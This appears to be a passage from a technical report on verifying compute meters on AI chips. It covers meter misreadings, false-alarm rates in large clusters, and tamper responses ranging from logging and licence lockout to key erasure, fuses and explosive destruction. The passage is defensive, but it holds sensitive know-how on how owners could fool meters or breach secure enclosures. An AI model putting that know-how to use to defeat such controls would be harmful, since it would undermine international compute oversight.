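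The losses are hard to estimate because they rise with the square of the current, so they depend on when people use electricity as well as how much. Unmetered street lights or an out-of-date list of connected homes can also create a gap. Even when the check clearly fails, it identifies only the street, and the company still has to find the house.

A meter on a data centre's supply has the same limitation, because the power used by a few chips with blanked meters could be smaller than the error in estimating how much the cooling and network equipment used.

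### Untampered meters that misread

Researchers at the University of Twente and the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences found that some electronic meters could give badly wrong readings without anyone tampering with them. They connected several three-phase meters in series with an old electromechanical one, so that all measured the same load, and tested them with heaters, energy-saving lamps and LED lamps with and without a dimmer.

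Without dimming, the electronic meters read between 2 and 11 per cent below the old one. With the dimmer turned far down, the current arrived in short, steep pulses and the readings diverged. For a combination of heater and lamps, the errors imply these readings for every 100 kilowatt-hours on the electromechanical meter:

| Electronic meter | Type of current sensor | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| First maker, built in 2013 | Rogowski coil | 365 |
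| First maker, built in 2007 | Rogowski coil | 376 |
| Another, built in 2007 | Current transformer | 96 |
| Another, built in 2014 | Hall sensor | 61 |

The first two meters agree to within about 3 per cent, but both read far too high. A majority vote among the first three would reject the most accurate one. Billing on the higher value would charge the customer for nearly four times the energy used, because that rule works only if false readings are always too low. An AI chip that counted the higher of two readings would depend on the same assumption.

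In further tests, some meters read up to 582 per cent too high. The Dutch metrology institute repeated the work and confirmed the misreadings. Critics replied that the loads were too extreme to represent normal households. *Sensitivity of static energy meter reading errors to changes in non-sinusoidal load* accepts that its loads may not be typical, but shows how unstable the errors can be. In the most extreme case, they ranged from five times the energy used to almost no energy recorded as the researchers gradually changed the dimmer's settings.

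The best evidence against the critics' claim that only an artificial load could cause such errors is in *EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms* (van den Brom, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2021). The team recorded currents at real sites, including homes, electric-car chargers and a livestock farm, and reproduced them in the laboratory to test 16 meters from six countries. Some errors reached several hundred per cent, even in meters that pass the present standards. One of the original Twente researchers was a co-author, so the check wasn't entirely independent.

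Dutch recalibration tests used a clean supply and a simple load, so a meter that misread in someone's home could pass. The power sensors on AI chips need testing under the hardest-to-measure workloads their owners could run. Otherwise, an owner could look for a program that makes the sensor read low without touching the hardware.

### From lorries and houses to AI chips

The most useful precedent is a second source of readings that the meter's holder can't easily reach, such as the electricity company's meter at the transformer. A chip could also store events as a tachograph does, keeping the longest disagreements and recording missing data as well as conflicting data. Allowing three hours without data would be far too lenient for a chip, which can do a great deal of work in that time.

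Inspection is harder to copy for AI chips. Nine million checks in two years, for a fleet of about six million vehicles, is roughly three checks for every four vehicles each year, and AI chips have no comparable inspectorate. A large data centre holds tens of thousands of chips in one building, so a single visit could cover many more devices than a roadside stop. Such visits wouldn't help with smuggled chips, whose location the inspectors don't know.

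The attackers differ even more. In almost every EU country, at least 80 per cent of road hauliers have fewer than ten employees, and they could buy a ready-made tampering device. A state could develop its own methods, rehearse them and put pressure on the inspectors. It would also gain much more from tampering with each meter than a haulier gains from a few extra hours on the road. Small firms could defeat a single sensor with a magnet, so a single compute meter is unlikely to withstand a state. A second source of data that stops hauliers might not stop a state either.

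## Whether a failed check means tampering or a fault

A failed check doesn't show why the readings disagree. The Dutch electricity meters gave very inaccurate readings although nobody had tampered with them, and a chip in a large AI cluster can malfunction in many more ways. Before accusing the owner, the verifier needs to know how often untampered chips fail the same check.

### Innocent causes

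| Cause | Effect on the readings | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | A power sensor slowly starts to read high or low | Grows over months on one chip |
| Ageing | An old chip may need more voltage, and so more power, for the same work | Grows over years on chips of the same age |
| Heat | A hot chip leaks more power and may slow its clock | Follows the temperature on many chips at once |
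| Firmware error | The code misses events or counts them twice | Starts with an update, on every chip that received it |
| Failing memory | A saved total comes back wrong | One chip, often with error messages |
| Silent computing error | The chip produces a wrong number and reports no error | One chip, now and then |
| Maintenance | A new part or a restart interrupts the running total | Matches the technicians' records |
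| New workload | The prediction doesn't fit the program | Every chip that runs the program |

A part can also keep working but slow down. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, calls this a gray failure and notes that it is harder to detect than a complete breakdown. A chip waiting for a slow link does less arithmetic per hour, so it could fail a check that predicts operations from running time. The circuit that compares the readings can also be faulty. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) raises this problem for checks for silent errors.

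The size of a disagreement may reveal little about its cause. When Alpay and Başaran applied their tolerance for 16-bit matrix products to an honestly computed product in 8-bit numbers, which round more coarsely, the difference was 2.6 times the tolerance. For their product with one changed bit, the difference was 3.3 times the tolerance. A verifier who saw only those two figures could hardly tell the change of format from the corrupted result.

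New hardware brings unfamiliar faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD's MI350X GPUs to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's. The new chips had memory faults and silent errors that appeared only at large scale, though their training-failure rate has since fallen to less than half its peak. A false-alarm rate measured on an older chip would probably be too low for a new chip's first months in use.

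### Failure rates in large clusters

Nobody has published how often compute meters disagree on honest chips. The closest evidence is how often faults interrupt training.

Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the failures, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent errors. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that firmware updates and similar maintenance interrupted the run at least once a day.

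The newest detailed figures come from a larger Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day and list the causes of 678 unexpected ones:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's main memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the PCIe link | 122 | 18.0% |
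| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Silent and other numerical errors | 37 | 5.5% |
| Storage drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Cooling | 2 | 0.3% |
| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 1 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 191 | 28.2% |

Some of these faults would look like tampering if they happened in a meter. For example, a firmware bug left some storage drives unable to write. If the same thing happened to the memory that holds a meter's total, the total would go back to an old value after every restart, as it would if an owner had cut the power on purpose.

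The table lists only one sensor fault, but a power sensor that drifts by 5 per cent doesn't stop a training run, so it wouldn't be listed. Sensors may therefore be less reliable than the table suggests, and drift could be one of the most common causes of failed checks.

Silent errors are also more common than the table suggests. Google's Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven of Google's computing platforms. If 1 chip in 10,000 had a falsified meter, these defective chips would outnumber the chips with falsified meters by ten to one, although a defect elsewhere on a chip wouldn't necessarily affect its meters.

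### False alarms across a fleet

Suppose each chip in a fleet of 100,000 has its readings compared once a minute, and an untampered chip has a one in a billion chance of failing each check. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the fleet undergoes about 52.6 billion checks a year and produces about 53 false alarms, roughly one a week.

An inspectorate could handle one false alarm a week, but that means only one honest check in a billion can fail, which is hard to achieve. In the earlier example, a tolerance of 15 per cent was three standard deviations of the random error. If those errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.27 per cent of honest checks fail, or 270 chips every minute. Reaching one in a billion takes about six standard deviations, or a 30 per cent tolerance. At 40 per cent use, that would let an owner hide about a third of the work. Averaging over a day allows a much narrower tolerance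 and needs far fewer checks.

Even a very wide tolerance doesn't prevent false alarms from broken parts. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year. To keep false alarms to 53 a year, no more than about 1 in 550 of those failures could disrupt the meters. That seems optimistic, because memory is the most common cause of failure. If 1 in 100 disrupted the meters, the fleet would have about 290 false alarms a year, no matter how rare random errors were.

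O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts can disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips even if they are rare on each one. The disruption grows quickly if each alarm stops a chip, because in ordinary large-scale training one stopped chip halts all the others. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. At that rate, fifty-three alarms a year would stop training for less than nine hours. If the chance of a false alarm were one in a million per check, an alarm would occur every ten minutes, and the job would spend nearly all its time restarting. Salpekar and colleagues' method lets most of the cluster continue while a failed group recovers and cuts the delay to three minutes, but with an alarm every ten minutes, about 30 per cent of the time would still be lost.

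Petrie and Aarne make infrequent false positives one of their design goals but give no target rate. They also suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate any that stop. But with about 80 ordinary failures a day across 100,000 chips, most of the silent accelerators would probably be broken rather than tampered with.

### The chance that a failed check means tampering

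If an honest chip has a one in a billion chance of failing the check each minute, its chance of failing at some point in a year is about 1 in 1,900, which we can round up to 1 in 1,000. Suppose that 1 chip in 10,000 has a falsified meter and that the check detects 99 per cent of falsified meters.

If ten chips in a fleet of 100,000 have falsified meters and the check detects 99 per cent of such chips, 9.9 of them fail on average. If 0.1 per cent of the other 99,990 chips also fail, that adds about 100 failures. The probability that a failed check means tampering is therefore 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 100), or about 9 per cent. About ten in eleven alarms are false, even though the check detects nearly all tampering, because honest chips far outnumber falsified ones.

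Google's engineers faced a similar problem when looking for silent errors. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of language models, describes a system that immediately repeated any training step with suspicious measurements. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and only 6 per cent of those repeats involved real hardware corruption. The false alarms did little harm because each led only to a repeated step. They would have done far more harm if the system had removed a chip each time.

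If the verifier has a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks' errors are independent, about 9.8 of the ten falsified chips fail both. An honest chip has a one in a million chance of failing both, which gives an expected 0.1 honest chips in the whole fleet. The probability that a chip failing both checks has been tampered with rises to 9.8 ÷ 9.9, or about 99 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose the cooling fails in a hall of 1,000 chips. The hot chips leak more power, so their energy readings rise above the prediction. Their clocks also slow to prevent damage, so they do fewer operations per hour than expected from their running time. Both checks therefore fail on all 1,000 chips. If the ten falsified chips elsewhere also fail both, the probability that a chip failing both checks has been tampered with is about 1 per cent, not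 99.

Complete cooling failures are rare, but milder shared causes occur every day. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes small daily swings in Llama 3's training speed to midday heat. A small shared cause matters more than its size suggests. The last column of this table assumes that one false alarm in ten comes from something that makes the second check fail too.

| Chips with falsified meters | One failed check | Two, independent errors | Two, one cause in ten shared |
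|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 1% |

Nobody knows which row is right, because no one has deployed these meters. Tampering is also unlikely to be spread evenly across owners. A treaty member that cheats might falsify the meters on every chip in one building, while most other owners falsify none. A verifier with other evidence against an owner could reasonably start from a higher row, but it would risk treating its own suspicion as confirmation.

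### Repeating the check

The easiest way to learn more is to run the same check again. If a temporary disturbance caused the first failure, the second check will probably pass. If a sensor has drifted, the check will keep failing, so ten failures in a row from one sensor are only slightly stronger evidence of tampering than one.

Faults tend to recur on the same machine. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of failures in AI clusters, cites earlier work in which a small share of servers caused most of the systematic failures. In Meta's job, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. Errors within a chip aren't independent either. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for over three million simulator hours and found that the errors followed regular patterns and that fewer than half were single wrong digits.

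A pass on the second attempt doesn't show whether the first failure was tampering or a fault. An owner who notices the failed check can stop interfering before the repeat, and some defects appear too rarely for a quick repeat to find them. Mitra and colleagues inserted checks into training programs on accelerators already known to be defective and found a median rate of one wrong result in about 1,100 hours (45 days) of checking.

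### Running a known test workload

The verifier can give the chip a test job whose operation count and energy use are already known. If the meters agree on the test job but not on the owner's program, the calibration may not cover that program. If they disagree on both, something is wrong with the chip or its meters.

Meta uses a similar test to find servers that make silent errors. Salpekar and colleagues run the same short training job on each server, with the same data, after switching off every feature that could make the results vary. Healthy servers produce identical results, so a different result suggests a fault. The same approach could test a meter, although energy readings would never match exactly.

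Comparing a chip only with its own earlier runs can miss a fault that repeats. Alpay and Başaran inserted a fault that gave the same wrong result on every run. A test of whether the runs matched did not detect it, but a check of the mathematics did. The equivalent check for a meter compares its reading with the known amount of work, because a counter that always misses a quarter of the events will still give consistent readings.

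An owner who can recognise the test could restore the true signals while it runs, so the test has to start without warning and look like ordinary work. This is difficult if the chip must first stop what it was doing.

### Looking for an enclosure alarm

An alarm from the secure enclosure at the same time as a failed check is much stronger evidence of tampering than a second failure of the same check, because the enclosure measures something different. If an untampered chip's enclosure gives a false alarm once in ten years, 100,000 chips will produce 10,000 false alarms a year, so the enclosure alone would be a poor guide. But the chance that a chip's enclosure gives a false alarm by coincidence in the same hour as a failed check is only about 1 in 88,000. Even if half of all attacks did not trigger the enclosure's alarm, the two alarms together would raise the probability of tampering from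 9 per cent to over 99.9 per cent.

The calculation fails if one event can cause both alarms, as a power surge might, or a technician moving a server without telling the verifier. The owner should send maintenance records to the verifier before the work begins, because an owner could write them afterwards to explain an alarm.

An enclosure that shows no sign of having been opened is only weak evidence against tampering, because an owner doesn't have to open it to interfere with a power sensor on the board, outside the enclosure.

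### Comparing a chip with its neighbours

Comparing a chip with its neighbours can show whether a failure has a shared cause. If every chip in a row fails at once and the room is hot, the cooling is the likely cause. If only one chip fails while its neighbours do the same work under the same conditions, the cause is probably in that chip. Large operators already find faulty machines this way. Salpekar and colleagues tested a tool that compares the progress of all the GPUs in a job. They caused about 1,500 failures on purpose, and the tool picked out the right server 97.8 per cent of the time.

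An owner who falsifies every meter in a building defeats this comparison, because the neighbouring meters are false too. The verifier then needs figures from other owners' chips. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* proposes comparing each GPU's fault rate with that of the fleet and isolating any GPU that is getting worse. A verifier could similarly compare each owner's rate of failed checks with that of other owners. If false alarms occur at a rate of 1 per 1,000 chips a year, an honest owner of 10,000 chips expects ten a year. The probability of 30 or more is less than one in a million if the alarms are independent, so a total that high would be hard to explain by chance, even though no single alarm would prove anything.

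The total might still have an innocent explanation, such as a bad batch of chips. Google's platforms differed nearly sixfold in their rates of silent corruption without any tampering, so the total has to be compared with that of chips of the same model and a similar age.

Error messages can help identify a fault. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster of 504 GPUs, uses Nvidia's numbered error codes to distinguish a card that has dropped out from a memory error or a bad link. A memory error logged just before a failed check makes a fault a more likely explanation for the failure. But if the log passes through the owner's software, the owner could add a false memory error to it.

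### Inspecting the chip

A broken seal or an added wire is direct evidence of tampering. An inspection that finds neither a fault nor a sign of tampering is harder to interpret. Mitra and colleagues report that when Google sent suspect chips that seemed worth investigating back to their makers, the makers found nothing wrong with 36 per cent of them. The makers often couldn't recreate the voltage, temperature and other conditions in which a chip had failed, and some of the returned chips had no defect.

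Unexplained disagreements are therefore normal in hardware that nobody has tampered with, so it would be unfair to treat "no fault found" as proof of tampering. But a covert adversary can also claim that a disagreement they caused is a normal one.

Another 7 per cent of the returned chips were damaged in transit, which is a good reason to inspect a suspect chip in place. A sealed enclosure makes that harder, because opening it may destroy the evidence or trigger the response. Inspection is also slow. Meta's investigations of numerical errors took from several hours to several days, even though its engineers could run any test on their own machines.

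To avoid investigating every crash, Google suspects a processor core when its machine has had at least five system crashes within 30 days, with at least 80 per cent of them on that core and at least three different functions involved. Repeated crashes in one function would point to a software bug instead. Further tests confirmed a fault in over 70 per cent of the suspected cores and cleared fewer than 10 per cent. The rest remained uncertain. A rule for meters could likewise require several failed checks on one chip, under different workloads, before anyone sends an inspector.

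### Delay and suspension

All of these steps take time, which an attacker can use. Petrie and Aarne want a breached enclosure to disable the chip before the attacker gets through, so an inspector who arrives two days later would be far too late. They worry even about the few seconds an enclosure might need to derive a key from its own physical properties, and prefer sensors that respond in about a millisecond.

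The verifier can suspend the chip while investigating a failed check. A suspended chip does no unmetered work, so the owner gains no computation from the delay, and an honest owner gets the chip back. With 53 false alarms a year and a two-day suspension for each, the fleet would lose about 2,500 chip-hours out of 876 million. A suspended chip would still have to accept the verifier's test workload, which is one of the better ways to clear it of tampering.

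Suspending the chip works well when the only evidence of tampering is a disagreement between readings. It works less well against an attacker who is already inside the enclosure, because they can keep looking for the signing key, or for the circuit that keeps the chip suspended, after the chip stops computing. An enclosure breach may therefore justify a faster response than a failed consistency check, even though the enclosure's sensors also give false alarms.

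## How a chip can respond to a failed check

Mild responses leave the chip running, moderate ones suspend it while someone investigates, and harsh ones erase its keys or destroy the chip. The trigger matters as much as the severity of the response. A failed check shows only that readings disagree, whereas an enclosure alarm suggests that something has physically changed around the chip.

In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor can slow or block the chip after a failed check, but it can't trigger the separate circuit that responds to a breach of the enclosure, so even a large disagreement between readings can't destroy the chip. In an earlier version of the design, described in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), every enclosure breach would permanently disable the accelerator. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues had made this optional.

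### Recording and reporting

The mildest response is a log entry. The chip writes the time, the conflicting readings and the kind of work it was doing to memory that keeps its contents without power. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, removing an entry from the middle creates a detectable mismatch. Removing the latest entries doesn't, so the chip also needs a count of entries that can't go down. Failed checks should be rare enough that the chip can keep this count by burning one fuse per entry. A log preserves evidence without burdening an honest owner, but it won't deter an owner who expects no inspection.

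A report gets the evidence to the verifier sooner, unless the owner blocks it. The regular "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne suggest avoids this problem, because blocking it raises the alarm. The chip has to sign each signal and include a fresh number from the verifier, or the owner could replay an old one. If the enclosure's sensors erase the signing key after a breach, the signals stop and the chip doesn't have to report the breach itself. Petrie and Aarne want the verifier to learn of a breach this way so that nobody later trusts the breached chip. If a smuggled chip stops signalling, the verifier learns that it is missing but not where it is.

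### Counting the higher reading

A chip can also respond to a disagreement between meters by recording the higher reading, as some electricity meters do. If the operation counter shows 75 units of work and the energy meter implies 100, the chip records 100, so the owner gains nothing by lowering the counter. The verifier can correct the record later if the energy meter proves faulty. This method needs no hardware beyond the meters, and the verifier could even apply it afterwards using the signed readings.

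The energy meter's operation count depends on the assumed energy per operation, which in the earlier example was 0.6 picojoules for 16-bit work and 0.3 for 8-bit work. A cautious verifier would assume 0.3 to avoid missing any 8-bit work, but would then count twice as many operations as the chip had done when an honest owner ran 16-bit work.

Random errors also push the total up, because the higher of two imprecise readings is usually too high. If the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of 5 per cent, taking the higher one every minute overstates the work by about 2 per cent on average. Taking the higher of two daily totals instead reduces the overstatement to about 0.05 per cent.

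### Throttling

Throttling limits what a chip can do without stopping it. O'Gara and colleagues describe limits on a single capability, such as memory transfers, and limits on all capabilities at once. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues suggests restricting the chip's power or blocking its external communication. A chip that can't communicate externally might still do small jobs, but it couldn't contribute to a large training run.

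Throttling is easy to undo, and a strict limit makes large training runs impractical. Under the 1 per cent limit in RAND's proposal, ten thousand chips would do the work of 100, and a twelve-day training run would take more than three years.

For an honest owner, however, one throttled chip could cause more trouble than one stopped chip. In ordinary large-scale training, the other 9,999 chips would wait for the slow one at every step, slowing the whole run to about 1 per cent of its normal speed. A slow chip is also harder to find than a stopped one, so it should send an alert to the owner's software when throttling begins.

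### Locking the chip until a new licence arrives

A licensed chip could respond to a failed check by setting its remaining allowance to zero, which locks the chip. A new licence would unlock it, so an honest owner would lose time but not the chip.

There is no reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because it may be in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. Petrie therefore bases his embedded security blocks on licences that expire. A chip that needs regular permission to run will stop if its licence is not renewed, without receiving any message.

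The 2024 flexHEG report proposes including a minimum firmware version in each licence, so that an owner can't indefinitely refuse an update that fixes a security flaw. With three-month licences, an owner could still ignore the update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but mean more work for the operator. For data centres isolated from the internet, the report suggests delivering licences through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

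A lock-out is reversible only while someone can issue licences. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the regulator's private key would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. He recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, and issuing licences that last for days so that a broken connection doesn't immediately stop legitimate work.

### Enclosure sensors

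The harsher responses usually depend on a signal from the secure enclosure. The most established sensor is a conductive mesh, a fine wire that winds back and forth through the enclosure wall. A circuit continuously measures the wire's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through the mesh. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, laser light, voltage disturbances, temperature and how fast the temperature changes. Some of these could detect an attack that leaves the wall intact.

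Radio can protect a whole server without a mesh. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) placed two antennas inside a metal case. The signal from one antenna reflects off everything in the case before it reaches the other, so moving or inserting an object changes what the second antenna receives. The system raises an alarm if the received signal differs by more than a set threshold from a reference recorded when the case was known to be intact.

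To test the system, the researchers had a robot push metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. In a working Dell server, where fans and temperature changes disturbed the signal, it reliably detected needles 1 millimetre thick at a depth of 40 millimetres over ten days.

These are good results for a prototype, but the server was an ordinary two-processor machine, and an AI server produces much more heat. Some parts of a case may also have poor radio coverage and need more antennas. Ten days with one server is too short to estimate a useful false-alarm rate. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, would have 12,500 servers, so one false alarm per server a year would mean about 34 a day.

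*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes a later version of the anti-tamper radio with an adjustable reflecting surface inside the case. Tuning the surface made detection more sensitive and reliable, which should help with moving fans and gaps in coverage.

### Erasing keys

Zeroization means erasing secret keys or other stored data so that nobody can recover them. Erasing a key is much faster than erasing all the data it protects. Overwriting an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory at 3 terabytes a second would take at least 27 milliseconds. If the data is encrypted, the chip only has to erase a key of perhaps 256 bits.

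Encryption doesn't protect data while the chip is working on it, because the arithmetic units need the actual numbers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, therefore calls for tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including the compute cores as well as the part that stores keys. It lists zeroization (erasing sensitive data) as a possible response to tampering.

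When a check fails, erasing the meter's signing key is more useful than erasing the model. Erasing the model would do little harm to an owner who tampers with the meter, because the owner can copy it elsewhere before opening the enclosure. After erasing the key, the chip can no longer sign reports, and nobody can steal the key to sign false ones. But the chip can still compute unless it also loses something it needs to run.

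O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing the key that a GPU needs to start up, or the calibration constants for its input and output circuits. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker who obtained one readable copy of encrypted firmware, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, could unlock every chip that used it. Calibration constants might be safer if they differed from chip to chip, but someone with the manufacturer's tuning procedure could work them out again.

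O'Gara and colleagues also suggest building part of the chip from reconfigurable logic, whose circuits do nothing useful until stored data sets their connections. Erasing that data would disable the circuits without damaging the hardware.

Zeroization permanently erases the chip's key, but the manufacturer may be able to return the chip to use by inspecting it, sealing it in a new enclosure and registering a new key. If the manufacturer is willing to do this, zeroization does much less harm after a false alarm than destroying the chip would.

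### Certified modules that erase their keys

Commercial hardware security modules, small computers that store and use cryptographic keys, have long used zeroization. The American standard FIPS 140 sets four levels of security for them. At levels 3 and 4, a module must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its most sensitive data.

Staat and colleagues describe two examples. Amazon's module, certified at level 3, has a hard metal case with a switch that detects tampering, and stores keys in memory that loses its contents without power. IBM's 4767, a plug-in card certified at level 4, has a protective mesh and monitors voltage and temperature. Simple switches protect less well against skilled attackers, but the IBM modules are expensive to make and need elaborate quality control.

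In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four products certified at level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM module. Both companies disclose little about their defences, so outsiders can't easily tell how strong those defences are. The 2024 flexHEG report considered it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures, but Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could.

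These modules are evidence that sensors and key erasure can work together in a commercial product, but weaker evidence that the approach would work for AI chips, which produce far more heat and need many more high-speed connections through the enclosure.

### Keys derived from the enclosure

A chip can derive its most important key from the enclosure instead of storing it. The key comes from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a measurement of tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can deliberately copy, such as variations in the electrical properties of the mesh in the enclosure's wall.

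Each time the chip starts, a circuit measures these properties, calculates a key from them and uses it to decrypt data that the chip needs. If someone drilled through the wall while the power was off, the measurements would change and the circuit would calculate the wrong key. This protection works without a battery. While the chip is running, the same circuit can monitor the enclosure and erase the key if it detects a breach.

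Petrie and Aarne's preference for faster sensors makes sense on a running chip. Deriving a key might take three seconds, and a needle moving at 1 centimetre a second would travel 3 centimetres in that time, compared with a hundredth of a millimetre in a millisecond.

The key must also pass along wires inside the enclosure after each calculation, and a probe might read it there. Generating many different keys wouldn't solve this, because the chip needs the same one each time to decrypt its stored data. Petrie and Aarne suggest positioning the wires so that an attacker would have to destroy the PUF to reach them.

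A broken enclosure can't produce its old key again, so the manufacturer would have to replace it and encrypt the chip's data with a new key. An honest owner would also need a replacement if heat or age changed the measurements too much. The 2024 flexHEG report lists the high temperatures of GPUs as a possible problem for calibrating enclosure sensors.

### Fuses and antifuses

The 2024 flexHEG report proposes permanently disabling a GPU with thousands or millions of one-time memory bits, such as fuses or antifuses, spread through the chip. Each bit would control a component, such as a multiplication circuit, that would stop working once the bit was set. Nearby capacitors would supply the energy to set the bits after a breach or a loss of power. The report favours antifuses because they are fairly simple to make and hard to reset, and it proposes placing them far below the chip's surface.

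Distributing the bits prevents an attacker from restoring the chip by repairing one connection. The report leaves open whether an automated chip-editing machine could repair antifuses quickly enough to be worthwhile. As with the security blocks, an attacker might settle for restoring part of the chip.

This response protects against further use of the chip, which erasing a signing key doesn't do. But it can't be undone after a false alarm, and the bits have to be part of the chip's original design.

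### Electrical and thermal destruction

Capacitors can also damage a chip that has no special fuses. They charge while the chip is running normally, then discharge after a breach and send a damaging voltage through important circuits. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for existing accelerators, since it needs fairly simple additions and no change to the main die. But the damage might be uneven, so testers would have to find out how much of the chip an attacker could still use.

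A more experimental proposal is to put a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that rapidly produces intense heat, on the chip's surface. A small electrical pulse would ignite the layer and destroy the wiring and transistors below. The manufacturer could add it when packaging the chip, without redesigning the circuits. The 2024 flexHEG report notes that destroying the chip this way would leave no doubt that it was disabled and might prevent an attacker from studying its design. It also warns that the layer would complicate manufacturing and could create safety problems.

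Neither form of damage can be reversed. O'Gara and colleagues mention other destructive methods, including materials that expand and crack the silicon, but don't report testing any of them on AI chips.

### The GPU tests presented in Las Vegas

The most direct evidence on destroying GPUs comes from *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas in August 2025. Florentine F (2025) tested whether small commercial explosive devices could destroy an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU. Licensed specialists supervised the experiments at suitable facilities.

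The talk lists eight tests with different devices and arrangements. Four destroyed the chip, one only dislodged it, and three were ineffective or unclear. Position strongly affected the result. An arrangement built into a modified heatsink, the metal part that carries heat away from the chip, broke the chip into fragments.

Florentine F concludes that the method can reliably destroy a GPU when properly positioned. The results show that the method can destroy a GPU, but not that it does so reliably, because the list contains only one test of the heatsink arrangement that worked. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent.

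Showing that a destructive response fails less than 1 per cent of the time would take about 300 tests without a failure. At $30,000 per chip, those tests would destroy $9 million of hardware, although faulty chips, which are cheaper, might be suitable for many of them.

The explosive also wasn't connected to a tamper sensor in the tests. Florentine F leaves that to future work, along with a certified container that people could handle and transport without a special licence. The talk still calls the approach suitable for immediate deployment, which seems premature. A false alarm could set off the explosive in a server and injure a technician, and owners would need permits, trained staff and a safe way to dispose of old hardware.

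### Protections that watch one another

O'Gara and colleagues propose interlocking several protections so that they check and trigger one another. (This is different from the flexHEG interlock, which controls the data entering and leaving an accelerator.) For example, the mesh might surround the battery while a radio sensor monitors the circuit that reads the mesh. If the radio sensor stopped responding, the battery's monitor could erase the keys.

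Interlocking means an attacker can't disable one protection without risking a response from another. It also makes attacks harder to develop, because studying one protection alone doesn't reveal how the whole system will behave.

More sensors can produce more false alarms. Suppose each chip has four sensors, each of which gives one false alarm every ten years. If any one of them can trigger the response, a fleet of 100,000 chips will have about 40,000 false responses a year. If the response requires alarms from two sensors within an hour, and the false alarms are independent, the fleet will have only one or two a year.

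This helps an attacker, who can set off one sensor and only have to defeat the other three. The attacker might also set off two sensors more than an hour apart, unless a single alarm at least locks the chip. A shared cause, such as a cooling failure, could set off several sensors at once.

### Power, speed and wiring

An owner can unplug a chip before opening its enclosure, so active sensors need a battery. Staat and colleagues would treat even a brief loss of power to the monitoring system as a breach, because someone could have tampered with it while it was off.

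Loss of power can help zeroize keys stored in memory that needs power to retain them, but fuses and destructive devices need energy to act, so they must respond before their supply runs out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that detects when a battery is nearly empty and triggers the response while enough energy remains.

They also suggest two layers of batteries. Technicians could replace the larger ones outside the enclosure while smaller ones inside kept the sensors running. If nobody replaced an outer battery within the time allowed for maintenance, the inner one would trigger the response. The sensors would need power during shipping and storage too, so an honest owner who forgot a chip in a warehouse could lose it.

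The required speed depends on the attack. A millisecond is much less time than it takes to push a needle through an enclosure wall, but a chip running at one billion cycles a second completes a million cycles in that time. A voltage disturbance aimed at one security check could be over long before an enclosure sensor responded. Detecting it requires a fast circuit on the chip, like the voltage detectors that Petrie would add to his security blocks.

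If one wire carried every alarm to the response circuit, cutting that wire would disable the protection. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose a distributed network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently. The wires could also carry a constantly changing signal, so that a cut wire or a signal that stopped changing would count as an alarm.

An attacker could also set off the response on purpose. The 2024 flexHEG report requires designs to prevent anyone from doing this to many GPUs at once. Keeping the response circuit off the network stops an attacker from triggering it with a remote command, but the sensors must also withstand anything an attacker could do to a whole data centre, such as interfering with its cooling.

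### Removing heat

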